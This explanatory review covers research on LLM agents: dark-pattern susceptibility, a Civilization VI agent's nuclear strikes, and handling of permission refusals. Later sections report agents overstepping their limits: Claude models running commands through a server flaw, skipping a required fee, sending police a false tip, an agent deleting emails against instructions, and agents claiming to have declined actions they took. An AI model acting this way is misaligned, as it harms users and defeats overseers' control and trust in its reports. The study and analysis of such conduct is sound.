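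*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) compared a nudge that adds a step to choosing the alternative with one that does not. The researchers ran 3,600 agents on six models in a simulated grocery shop, where each agent had to choose one of two products in each of six categories. In one group, the shop had preselected a product, so choosing the other took an extra action. In another, a label said that one product had the highest customer satisfaction, and choosing either product took the same effort. The researchers varied which product the nudge favoured, so if it had no effect, agents would choose the favoured product half the time.

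| Reasoning setting | No nudge | Preselected product | Satisfaction label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | about 50% | 92% | 96% |
| High | about 50% | 86% | 98% |

The label had a larger effect than preselection, although it saved the agent no work. A shift this large therefore doesn't require a difference in effort. Effort may not be the main reason preselection works either, since an agent could take a preselected product as a recommendation. Turning on high reasoning reduced how often Gemini 3.5 Flash chose the preselected product from 84% to 48%, although changing the selection took just as much work as before. As in the previous study, neither product was objectively better, so these figures show how much the agents were influenced but not whether they chose worse products.

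Promotional cues may also shorten the search. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 14 tasks, using copies of shopping, travel, restaurant and housing sites. Most runs included a value or preference to follow, such as frugality or a vegan diet. Six tasks had discount, bestseller or popularity badges. The table gives the average number of steps in runs with a value to follow, from a set of 427 completed runs.

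| Agent | Tasks without badges | Tasks with badges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.9 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| OpenAI Operator | 4.6 | 3.8 |

The difference was statistically significant for every agent except Operator. When asked to buy headphones for a frugal user, agents consistently chose the first pair with a discount badge and called it the frugal choice, even though comparable pairs without a badge were cheaper. They clearly substituted a discounted pair for a cheaper one, but their stated reasoning doesn't show it.

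The step counts are weaker evidence. The badges were on some tasks and not on others, and shopping tasks were shorter anyway. Gebreegziabher and colleagues controlled for the type of task, but only running the same task with and without badges would show whether the badges changed the number of steps. Runs whose actions matched the user's values averaged 1.8 more steps than runs whose actions did not. A longer search may have helped the agent match those values, or the values that were easier to follow may have come up in longer tasks.

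Sellers have a reason to exploit such cues, and some product text may already be changing. Frey and Ethayarajh studied more than six million listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers. They measured how much a listing's text helps one model predict whether another would select the product. This measure rose by 0.143 bits after the release of ChatGPT, over 40% of the maximum possible increase. A study with people found little or no change in how much they learned from the listings. The data cannot show whether sellers intended this effect, and a more predictable decision is not necessarily worse for the buyer.

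### Obstruction, pop-ups and consent banners

Obstruction seems to affect agents much more in *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) than in the simulated marketplaces. The benchmark has 600 generated tasks, each with one avoidable dark pattern and a matching page without it. On the 80 obstruction tasks, the pattern worked on agents in 86 to 100% of runs, depending on the agent, and on people in 44%. Across all the generated tasks, agents succeeded at least 98.7% of the time when the dark pattern was absent, so they could do the tasks themselves.

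Several differences could explain the gap between these figures and the 5-point drop for GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents here used older models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-5, and had at most 15 steps, compared with 250 in the marketplaces. Each page centred on a single trap, and the designs could be deceptive. The software that generated the pages also revised each pattern once, based on an agent's attempt at the task, to make it harder to avoid. Cuvin and colleagues measured whether the pattern worked, rather than whether the agent ended up with the best of many products. The 5-point drop is therefore a poor estimate of the effect of deliberate obstruction, as the 86 to 100% is of the effect of a few extra clicks in an ordinary shop.

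A second model that pointed out dark patterns reduced their overall success by an average of 28.6%, with the biggest improvements on false urgency and claims of popularity. The warnings helped less when a pattern took several steps to avoid, and agents still had trouble with these patterns even after the second model had identified them.

More reasoning had mixed effects across these studies. High reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's result in the standard steered shop from 51.7% to 90.0%. In *DECEPTICON*, giving Gemini 2.5 Flash more room to reason raised the success rate of dark patterns from 38% to 71%. The model's task success also rose, from 16% to 27%, so part of the increase may come from agents getting far enough to encounter the dark patterns. In one run with extra reasoning, the agent closed a pop-up advertising an air fryer, later recalled the pop-up as a possible sign of quality, and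 bought that air fryer.

Whether the extra steps are compulsory also matters. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six agents on 16 designs. When a site added unnecessary steps that every user had to complete, as a compulsory confirmation screen would, at least five of the six agents got through them. When a site had already ticked a box that shared the user's data, four agents left it ticked, although two of them had noticed it. The other two agents, Operator and Claude's computer-use agent, stopped to ask the user.

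Tang and colleagues conclude that agents put finishing the task ahead of protective actions that take extra effort. Their examples fit this, but unticking a box takes only one click. One agent reasoned that the box was already ticked and needed no attention, which sounds more like misreading the form than deciding to save effort.

Cookie banners offer a similar choice, because accepting everything often takes one click and refusing takes several. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) tested three models on three banners, ten times each. The "Accept All" button was always visible, while the option to refuse was in a separate settings panel.

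| Banner | GPT-4o accepted | Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted | Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footer that the agent could ignore | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Window that blocked the page | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Window with sensational, contradictory wording | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

No model opened the settings panel, which is consistent with extra steps deterring agents. GPT-4o's results also fit this explanation, since it accepted only when a normally worded banner was in its way. But the other two models clicked to accept a footer that they could have ignored, which took more work than doing nothing. They may have learned that people usually click "Accept". A banner with "Accept" and "Refuse" buttons side by side would help to distinguish this habit from avoidance of extra steps, but the experiment did not include one.

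*Beyond the Landing Page* (2026) recorded a browser agent's web traffic and found that its browser contacted an average of 9.0 new domains in the seconds after a click on a consent banner, compared with 0.4 after an ordinary click. An agent asked to look up a price can report it correctly without telling the user that it also agreed to tracking.

Pop-ups interrupt the task, and agents often respond to them when they should close them. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (Shi, Fang and Chen, 2026) found that pop-ups disrupted shopping agents more than banners did, perhaps because a banner can stay at the edge of the page. GPT-5.1 was fairly robust to both, while GPT-4o often clicked misleading pop-ups. In *WAREX* (2025), the best of three agents clicked a malicious pop-up 87% of the time. Some agents then continued the task on the fake site it led to, where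 one searched for the laptop its user wanted.

How hard it is to close a pop-up depends on how the agent reads the page. Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *SusBench* that both people and agents that saw only screenshots had the most trouble with faint close buttons. Agents that also received the page's code avoided these pop-ups more often, probably because the code listed the close button like any other. But screenshot-only agents were better at avoiding advertisements disguised as ordinary buttons, by almost 40 points in some comparisons.

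### When stopping early is rational

An agent may be right to stop at the first acceptable product, because every page it reads costs money to process and keeps the user waiting. Few people would want an agent to read 88 pages to save a dollar on a kettle. Under the rule in the first section, settling for less is justified when the money and time spent on further effort would probably outweigh the gain.

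*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) works out a version of this rule for an agent that has asked a person for help and can keep searching while it waits. Suppose that *k* searches have failed and the next one has a probability *q*(*k*) of success. Success saves the fee *η* for the person's answer and an expected wait of 1/*a* periods, each costing *w*. If a search costs *c*, another one is worthwhile as long as

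*c* ≤ *q*(*k*) × (*η* + *w*/*a*)

In one example, the agent should stop after five failures. A shopper's version would replace the savings in brackets with the expected improvement in the product.

An agent that looks only one step ahead can stop too soon. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) proves that, when the payoffs are known, stopping is optimal only if no later stopping point has a higher net payoff. For example, the second and third pages of search results may add nothing, but the fourth may have a product good enough to justify reading all three. An agent that doesn't know the payoffs has to compare expected payoffs, given what it has seen so far.

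The agents in the simulated marketplaces had little rational reason to stop searching early. Users had asked for the best product, and the agents had no time limit and a budget of 250 steps, which no run used up. In steered runs where they missed the best product, their purchases scored about 0.11 on average, on a scale where 1 is the best product and 0 is one that fails a requirement or only just meets the minimum. The scale penalises near misses heavily, but these purchases were generally poor substitutes.

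With the modified harness, GPT-5.6 Terra got the best product in 55 more runs out of 100, but took 2.6 times as long. If cost is proportional to runtime, the modified harness adds 1.6 times the cost of an ordinary run. As a rough estimate, it is worth using when the best product is worth more than the alternative by at least 2.9 times the cost of an ordinary run (1.6 / 0.55). If an ordinary run costs 50 cents, that is about $1.45. The difference in value could easily exceed that for a laptop, but perhaps not for a carton of milk.

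The most direct evidence against the objection comes from the tests with two open tabs and with the satisfaction label. Their options took equal effort, so saving steps can't explain the shifts in choice. The neutral version of the hard marketplace is further evidence, because the same agent searched when no promoted product was in view. The studies of badges and cookie banners can't rule out rational stopping, since they neither assign a penalty to extra steps nor establish what the user would gain from them.

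A stronger shopping experiment would tell the agent the cost of opening each page and vary how much better the hidden product is. A rational agent should search more when the possible gain is larger and less when each page costs more. Evidence from search tools suggests that many agents would not do this reliably. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Qwen3-8B stopped earlier when it was allowed to answer without evidence, but it did so regardless of what it had found. Agents given a step budget tended to stop at the deadline. Telling agents the cost of a search, or even the correct stopping rule, was not enough to make them stop when the evidence justified stopping.

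## A Civilization VI game in which the peaceful options did not work

In a Civilization VI game that Liam Wilkinson of the Tony Blair Institute described in June 2026, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 launched two nuclear strikes after several less drastic options had failed. Shopping agents often settled for a product that was easier to reach, but this agent turned to an option that took fifty turns to prepare. Because its tools were faulty, the strikes alone don't show that the model tends to escalate.

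In Civilization VI, players build cities, develop technology and compete with rival civilisations, often for more than 300 turns. A player can win through science, culture, conquest, religion, diplomacy or total score. The agent plays entirely through text tools and does not see the screen.

### How Portugal came to use nuclear weapons

The agent played Portugal and was trying to stop France from winning by culture. A player wins this way by attracting more foreign tourists than any rival has domestic ones. Portugal had several possible responses:

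| Response | How it could have helped | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Build up its own culture | France would need more tourists to win | The agent could not activate its culture units |
| Attack with ordinary troops | Portugal could capture French cities | Melee combat did no damage |
| Complete the space project | Portugal could win first | A bug blocked the project |
| Develop nuclear weapons | Portugal could damage French cities | The agent struck twice, after fifty turns of development |

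France had not won by culture when the game ended, but Portugal lost anyway, to a diplomatic victory.

The combat fault probably ruled out a conventional war of conquest too, because only melee units can capture a city in Civilization VI. The space project may have been the biggest loss, because in 23 later games with the same software, agents won only three times, always through technology. Claude Opus 4.6 won two of those games.

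The agent did not lose sight of its goal when it gave up on peaceful options that did not work, because it could only take actions that were available. Nuclear weapons were a defensible substitute if nothing else could slow France down. But they could not win the game for Portugal, and fifty turns was a long time to spend on one rival.

The agent's clearest mistake was that it did not watch the diplomatic race, though a broken tool may partly explain this. The agent later noted a fault in its progress tool, which is supposed to report how close every player is to each kind of victory. If the agent checked the tool regularly and got bad information, it had some excuse, but if it discovered the fault only at the end, it had probably not been checking. If it knew about the fault early, it should have looked for the information elsewhere, for example with the separate tool for the World Congress,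 the assembly whose votes can award diplomatic victory points.

Wilkinson also described a game in which the agent ignored warnings about a rival's religion. The agent had the information, so a broken or unused tool can't explain the oversight. An agent neglected a threat in both games, but only this one is good evidence of a problem with the agent's attention.

### What the tool list adds

Glama, a directory of software that connects agents to tools, has a June 2026 list of the game's tools. The list may be newer than the Portugal game, so it is only a rough guide to what the agent could do.

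None of the listed tools launches a nuclear weapon. The closest is `run_lua`, described in the list as an "advanced escape hatch", which runs any code the agent writes inside the game. If there was also no launch tool when the agent played Portugal, it probably had to write code to launch its strikes. In that case, the nuclear option would have been harder to carry out than the options it replaced, so a preference for easy actions could not explain the choice.

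It matters whether the agent also tried to get around the other faults with code. If it wrote code for its missiles but never for its space project, that would suggest it preferred missiles. If it tried hard to repair the space project first, that would suggest it used nuclear weapons as a last resort. The trajectory would be better evidence of this than the agent's own explanation of its strategy.

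The list also shows that some options were unavailable in practice. It includes spy missions to steal great works, which could have weakened French culture. But a spy must be in the target city to carry out a mission, and the listed actions let a spy travel only to the player's own cities and to city-states (small independent powers). Stealing from France therefore seems to have been impossible. The list has an action for activating Great People, but none for staging a concert with a Rock Band, a late-game unit that attracts tourists.

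Some peaceful tools probably did work, including those for trade, alliances and voting in the World Congress. It is unclear whether any of them could have stopped France in time.

### Three explanations and a way to test them

There are at least three possible explanations for the strikes. The model may tend to escalate. It may have focused too narrowly on France and lost track of the other players. Or the faults may have left it with so few options that nuclear weapons were the best one remaining.

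The order of events favours the third explanation, since the agent turned to nuclear weapons after other options had failed. Its neglect of the diplomatic race favours fixation, unless the broken progress tool explains that neglect. The strikes are weak evidence of a preference for escalation, because a player without that preference might have done the same thing with the same faulty tools. The explanations can also be true together. An agent could turn to nuclear weapons because of the faults and then become too absorbed in the programme to notice anything else.

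Researchers could separate them by loading a save from just before the nuclear programme began and replaying the game with different parts of the software repaired. Each explanation predicts a different result:

| Explanation | If the three blocked options worked | If the agent saw everyone's victory progress each turn |
|---|---|---|
| Taste for escalation | It would often choose nuclear weapons anyway | It would still favour nuclear weapons, whoever was ahead |
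| Fixation on France | It would use the repaired options, but mainly against France | It would still neglect the diplomatic race |
| Too few working options | It would rarely choose nuclear weapons | It would respond to the diplomatic race as far as its tools allowed |

Researchers would also need to replay the faulty version many times, because a model can make different choices from the same position. A full game costs $31 to $229 in model fees and takes two to eight hours. Twenty replays each of the faulty version and the two repaired ones would cost at most about $13,700, and probably much less, since each replay would start in the middle of the game.

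### How often agents check on their rivals

*CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) turned the software into a benchmark and reported 23 full games from April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 played eight games each, Gemini 3.1 Pro played six and Kimi K2.5 played one.

The Portugal game is probably not one of the 23 runs, because it appears to predate them. Andrews and colleagues included only games that used a fixed version of the scenario, instructions and harness, reached an end and had complete logs. According to the dataset's Hugging Face page, a flag marks the admissible games, so anyone with the data can check whether the Portugal game is among them. None of these criteria excludes a game because a tool was faulty, so smaller versions of Portugal's problem may have affected the 23 runs as well.

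A person playing Civilization sees the map, scores and alerts automatically, but an agent gets information about the game only by calling tools. If it never calls the progress tool, it may miss that a rival is about to win. Agents were instructed to check every player's progress every 20 turns, but they did so only once every 30 to 75 turns, depending on the model. They also did not monitor the wider game more often as it neared its end. The tool's description in the June list has a looser recommendation of 20 to 30 turns, and the most frequent checkers were close to that.

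In all 20 defeats, the progress tool would have revealed a rival's coming victory at least 20 turns before the game ended. In eight of them, the agent did not call it at all during those last 20 turns. (The paper's first version gave the total as seven, but its figures for the individual models add up to eight.)

| Model | Defeats | No check in the last 20 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 4 |
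| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 | 0 |

These eight defeats are evidence of poor monitoring, because the agents had the tool and the advice to use it. They do not show that checking would have saved the game, since the agents in the other 12 defeats did check and still lost. An agent that checked 25 turns before the end also counts as having missed the threat, even if it spent the remaining turns trying to stop it.

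### Blocked plans and dropped plans

Andrews and colleagues also measured whether agents carry out their stated plans. At the end of each turn, the agent has to write a short diary entry that includes concrete plans for the next five to ten turns. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted individual commitments, such as "Found second city", and judged from the record whether the agent carried them out within ten turns. Haiku agreed with a human judge 92% of the time on a sample of 50 commitments.

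The score, called RAG@10 (for "reflection–action gap"), gives half credit for partial execution:

RAG@10 = (executed + 0.5 × partially executed) / all commitments

For example, an agent scores 60% if it makes ten commitments, carries out five and partly carries out two. Despite the name, a higher score means a smaller gap. Kimi K2.5 made too few commitments to be scored. The table shows the other three models' scores, with shorter and longer deadlines for comparison.

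| Model | Within 5 turns | Within 10 turns | Within 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.6% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.0% | 65.8% | 68.4% |
| All three | 40.8% | 57.7% | 63.4% |

Some plans were just late, particularly Claude's. But after 20 turns, the agents had not carried out 27.5% of their commitments and had carried out another 18.3% only in part. The differences between models are less certain because the analysis covers only 142 commitments from 13 games, the researchers did not choose them at random, and the models' uncertainty ranges overlap.

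The score's main weakness for studying tool friction is that it cannot distinguish a plan the agent dropped from one that something blocked. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that a low score can reflect sensible replanning or an impossible plan as well as poor follow-through. For example, if a rival settles the site of a planned city, the agent should change its plan, but its score falls just as it would if it had forgotten the plan.

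The Portugal game shows how misleading this could be. If the agent had written that it would launch the space project within ten turns, the bug would have made that a failed commitment. Its nuclear programme would have scored well, because the agent kept working on it for fifty turns and then used the weapons, even though this did not prevent its defeat.

Researchers could get a better measure from the game logs. For each plan that an agent did not carry out, they could look for a relevant tool call and read the result. A missing call would suggest that the agent forgot the plan or changed its mind, while an error would suggest that something blocked it. They would also have to check that apparently successful calls had an effect, since an attack that does no damage may not return an error.

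Some of the unexecuted commitments are easier to judge than others. One was "Check victory progress", which takes a single call, so the agent has little excuse for not making it unless the tool was broken. Founding a city requires a settler, a safe route and a free site, so an agent can fail to do it for many reasons other than forgetting.

### What a nuclear strike says about a model

*To Nuke or Not to Nuke* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied nuclear decisions in an older game, Civilization V. Its data come from a different benchmark, also called CivBench, in which the language model sets the strategy and conventional game software moves the units. A setting from 0 to 100 controls whether that software may use nuclear weapons. It starts at 50, and at 100 the software may launch whenever its tactical conditions are met.

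Chen and colleagues found 130 moments when a model had raised this setting by at least 10 points or put it at 80 or higher. They then gave each situation to 13 models, three times with each of eight versions of the prompt, and collected just over 40,000 decisions. Several of their results affect how much we can conclude from the Portugal game.

A single decision is an unreliable guide to how a model behaves. In three replays of one situation, GLM-4.7 raised the setting from 50 to 60 in one, 80 in another and 100 in the third. Someone who saw only one replay could describe the model as fairly cautious or as ready to launch, depending on which one they saw. With the original prompts, the average increase ranged from 0.4 points for Kimi K2.6 to 7.4 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is less than in the original games. A smaller increase would be expected because the replays started from moments selected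 because a model had already escalated, although the replays also used different models. The events that make Wilkinson's game memorable also make it a poor guide to how often Claude Opus 4.6 uses nuclear weapons.

Models' choices also depend on the options available. Chen and colleagues point out that some earlier war simulations made nuclear escalation one of the most prominent choices. In one, models crossed the nuclear threshold in 95% of games. In two other studies, models never used nuclear weapons, but the scenarios did not offer them. Neither result is much evidence of the models' preferences unless the alternatives are comparable. A fault can also remove options, just as a scenario's designer can, but the researchers may not know it has happened.

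Reading past reasoning can also keep an agent on the same course. In the Civilization V replays, removing the written reasons for earlier decisions lowered the nuclear setting by an average of 7.1 points, even though a different model had often written those reasons. An agent in Civilization VI can reread its own diary, so fifty turns of entries about France and nuclear weapons could have made the agent less likely to change course. Replaying the Portugal game without the explanations in the diary would test this.

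The result closest to Portugal's situation comes from 880 written traces in which the models explicitly discussed ethics, nearly always because the prompt told them to. Models that argued that conventional forces were sufficient set the nuclear level about 10 points lower, other stated reasons being equal. This is only a correlation, and a model may give that reason after deciding on restraint. But the Portugal agent could not truthfully have made that argument, because melee combat was broken.

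## Refused permission and requests for confirmation

In the Portugal game, bugs had blocked the peaceful options, and nobody had a reason to object if the agent found another way to win. But when an agent is refused permission, someone has blocked the action on purpose and may not want the agent to reach the same result another way. The agent should therefore stop, ask or report the refusal, even if it could get around it.

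### One error message, two causes

Suppose a manager asks an agent for a report on staffing costs. The agent tries to open the salary spreadsheet, and the tool result is "Error: permission denied". It then finds an older copy in a backup folder that it can open. Whether it should use the copy depends on why the first call failed:

- The personnel department may keep individual salaries from managers. Using the copy would defeat that restriction.
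- An administrator may have moved the folder and forgotten to restore the manager's access. Using the copy would then do no harm, as long as the agent said that it was out of date.

The agent receives the same words and the same error flag either way. Some services make the two cases even harder to tell apart by returning "not found" for a file that the caller isn't allowed to see, to avoid revealing that it exists. If the message had been "503 Service Unavailable", the copy would have been a sensible substitute, because nothing would have suggested that the manager wasn't allowed to see the file.

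The agent should ask the manager, because it needs to know whether it may use the tool at all. The earlier calculation about retries doesn't help here, since it depends on how likely the tool is to work. If the error was a mistake, asking takes a minute of her time, but if the agent guesses wrong, it could show her everyone's pay. She may not be able to lift the restriction herself, but she can find out who can.

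### What Claude did on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models went further than they should have on real websites. The cases fall into four categories: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits in Claude's own tool for fetching pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House, and described the real-world impact as minimal.

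Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes passages that describe most of these behaviours as forms of "persistence", in which Claude could not complete a task and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". In one case, Claude Mythos 5 was helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project and queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee. Users can often pay such a fee, so the agent should have told the researcher about it and let them decide whether to pay.

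In another case, Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university-hosted tool that it needed for a scientific analysis, and it ran commands on the university's server. The tool may have been down. An outage would justify looking for a different tool, but it would not give the model permission to run commands on the server.

The best-known case does not fit the pattern, because no call had failed and friction therefore can't explain what the agent did. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been told to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages, and it sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions prohibited logins, purchases and several other actions, but not submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content. The police system flagged the tip as spam and nobody investigated it, but the department called the two-month delay in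 detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Bot Mutiny also reports that the company has moved some public evaluations offline or stopped running them, and is moving its internal agents to more contained infrastructure. It has also built tools that blocked every described case in tests. Nearly all of these changes are to the software around the model. Anthropic acknowledged that alignment training alone is not yet sufficient.

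Examples can't show how often agents circumvent restrictions. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of Anthropic's safety report on Mythos Preview, says the company's monitoring found the model doing so in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single response, and a long run can contain hundreds. With 100 completions per run, that rate could mean a case in nearly 1% of runs. The true rate could also be higher than the reported one, because monitoring can miss cases.

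### Whether agents know when to stop

AgentAbstain, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues that covers missing details, failed tools and other reasons not to act, has 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair has a normal task and a version with one change that makes acting wrong. An agent passes a pair only if it does the normal task and openly declines the changed one, either by refusing or by asking for clarification. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero.

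The table averages the share of pairs passed over all 17 models.

| Reason not to act | When the agent can notice it | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | Before using any tool | 51% |
| Ambiguous action | Before using any tool | 39% |
| Conflicting constraints | Before using any tool | 33% |
| High stakes | Before using any tool | 36% |
| No suitable tool | Before using any tool | 67% |
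| Failure of a critical tool | During the run | 56% |
| Conflicting evidence | During the run | 28% |
| Risk discovered along the way | During the run | 55% |

None of the eight categories tests a plain refusal of permission. The closest are a missing tool and a failed one, where models did relatively well. Those scores may overstate how well agents handle refusals, because the agent in those tasks lacks the means to act, while an agent that is refused permission often has another way to act.

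Liu and colleagues sort each run by whether the agent took the critical action and whether it told the user that it was declining. The agent openly declined in 59.9% of the runs where it should have. They have no separate category for silent workarounds, so when Claude Opus 4.7 replaced a required verification tool with another one, they counted the run as "no abstention", along with runs where an agent never noticed a problem. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how many of the "no abstention" runs were workarounds.

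In another 2.6% of runs, the agent took the action and then claimed to have declined. This is worse than saying nothing, because it gives the user a false reason not to check. GPT-5.1 did this in 10.1% of the runs that involved changing something, and GPT-5.2 in 8.6%. In one task, three models tried to transfer $5 million, and only an error about the low balance in the simulated account stopped them.

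The next table gives the results by model. The third column shows how often the model declined when it should have, counting only pairs where it could do the normal task. The last column restricts this figure to failures of a critical tool.

| Model | Pairs passed | Declined when it should have | Declined after a critical tool failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 65.7% | 60.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.4% | 77.6% | 96.2% |
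| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.4% | 65.4% | 87.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 59.8% | 92.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.7% | 61.8% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5 | 49.6% | 66.5% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.7% | 64.0% | 96.2% |
| GLM-5 | 47.8% | 59.1% | 57.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 46.2% | 58.2% | 88.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.9% | 59.2% | 100.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 41.9% | 49.6% | 70.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41.4% | 50.2% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 40.6% | 53.2% | 95.8% |
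| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.7% | 43.4% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9% | 42.3% | 46.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.4% | 53.2% | 56.2% |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 40.9% | 81.0% |

Of the two leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 90.5% of the normal tasks and declined 65.4% of the changed ones, while Claude Opus 4.7 completed 76.5% and declined 79.0%. Opus was the only model that declined changed tasks at a higher rate than it completed normal ones.

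The GPT-5 models nearly always stopped after a critical tool failed, but this may reflect a habit of stopping at any error rather than good judgement. In ComplexMCP, GPT-5.1 also stopped after a temporary network error, when it should have retried. The pairs in AgentAbstain penalise a model that refuses everything, but not one that stops at every error, because the tools work in the normal version. Stopping at every error could therefore raise a model's score in AgentAbstain and lower it in ComplexMCP. The figures in the last column also come from fewer than 40 pairs per model.

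### When nothing enforces the limit

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents keep to limits that exist only in the user's request. They collected 44 real cases in which an agent had overstepped and expanded them into 286 tasks. In one, the user wants help with a compilation error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but it also posts sensitive code in a reply from the user's account.

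Zhang and colleagues tested four models in three harnesses at low and high reasoning effort, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. Zhang and colleagues built the tasks around situations in which agents had already gone wrong, so their conclusion that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one is too strong. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) points out that nobody has a comparable figure for everyday use.

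The study also does not show what agents do after a refusal, because the researchers deliberately put no access controls on the unauthorised actions. A harness that blocked those actions would have prevented many of the violations, but some agents might then have looked for a workaround. We can't tell how many from this experiment.

In matched tasks, agents exceeded their authority in 23.5% of runs with a harmless pressure in their instructions or surroundings, compared with 17.6% of runs with a malicious instruction planted there. The rate was similar whether or not they finished the task, at 19.1% of completed runs and about 20% of incomplete ones. In one incomplete run, Gemini 3.8 Flash had to find a quarterly target in its workspace, but it searched outside the workspace and read a private finance file before running out of steps. Overall, agents exceeded their authority about as often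 at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%).

Zhang and colleagues let agents consult a simulated user at any point, who would refuse any proposal that went beyond the request. Agents that consulted this user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. Asking probably helps, since the user would refuse, but an agent that is being careful in a given run may be more likely both to ask and to stay within its limits.

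The timing of an agent's policy check also matters. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tests agents in company systems where a policy determines whether they may act. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and Sol, looked up the policy before acting in 93% of runs. When the action was unauthorised, they did harm before they had enough evidence in 7.2% and 9.7% of runs, compared with 32.8% across all the models. When they had enough evidence first, the four strongest configurations decided correctly in 97 to 100% of unauthorised cases, compared with 55 to 60% for the two Doubao models.

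This seems to conflict with *AgentAbstain*, where agents that kept going had usually already read the reason to stop. One likely explanation is that a policy states the limit outright, while an agent that finds two conflicting records has to infer that it should not act. The strongest models in *DEPUTYBENCH* are also newer.

### How approval requests work

When an action requires confirmation, the agent can still take it if someone agrees. A typical harness checks each proposed tool call against a set of rules, runs the calls they allow and blocks those they forbid. For the rest, it pauses and shows the user the proposed action. If the user agrees, the call runs and the agent gets the usual tool result. Otherwise, the agent gets a message that the user declined. Many products also let the user approve similar calls in advance, because frequent requests are tiring and people may start agreeing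 without reading them.

A pause for confirmation is reliable only if the harness enforces it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". SmarterArticles reports that the agent began deleting emails anyway, and continued after she told it to stop. The same setup had worked for weeks on a smaller test inbox, but the instruction had apparently dropped out when the software condensed a larger inbox to fit the model's context window. A rule in the harness would not have depended on what remained in the context.

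Neither AgentAbstain nor the study by Zhang and colleagues measures whether agents avoid actions that need approval. In Zhang and colleagues' study, agents consulted the user before finishing in only 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 asked most often, in 45.6% of its runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often, in 8.3%. But asking was optional, and agents that didn't ask may have seen no need to. Wynter's coding agents kept more features when deleting a file needed approval, but in that study the action that needed approval was the shortcut. None of these studies requires approval for the better action while allowing a worse one without it.

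Agents might avoid some actions that need confirmation because a model trained mostly without a person to answer its requests may learn that asking does not help. This is only a guess. Avoiding a confirmation is also not always a mistake. If two actions give the same result and the user has allowed both, choosing the one that needs no approval saves the user an interruption. The user loses something only when the agent accepts a worse result to avoid asking.

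### Should an agent look for another way?

*Agency is the New Resilience*, an essay from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, treats finding another way when one is blocked as one of the main strengths of agents. In its example, a person wants the exact date of their graduation but has no access to the university's database. An agent could look for old emails, a calendar invitation for the celebration dinner or photographs of the ceremony. The essay recommends similar flexibility when a service changes its interface or a file moves, but adds that agents should stay within the boundaries people have set for them.

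Soto (2026), in *When One Task Becomes Another*, argues that an agent can keep a legitimate goal and still devise workarounds that exceed the authority it received for the original task. Soto wants the surrounding system to authorise the agent again whenever the task changes materially, so that what the agent may do does not depend on its drive to finish.

GitHub Next does not defend crossing a boundary, so its position is closer to Soto's than it first appears. They differ on whether limits set in advance are enough. The false police tip supports Soto's position, because the instructions prohibited many actions but not that one, and no list can anticipate every workaround an agent might invent.

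Some evidence also suggests that agents handle changes in permission badly. *CoSec* (2026) classified 795 security failures that followed such a change. In 29.9% of them, the agent carried on with earlier work as if nothing had changed, and in 19.4% it kept using a permission that no longer applied. These are shares of the failures, so they do not measure how often agents fail.

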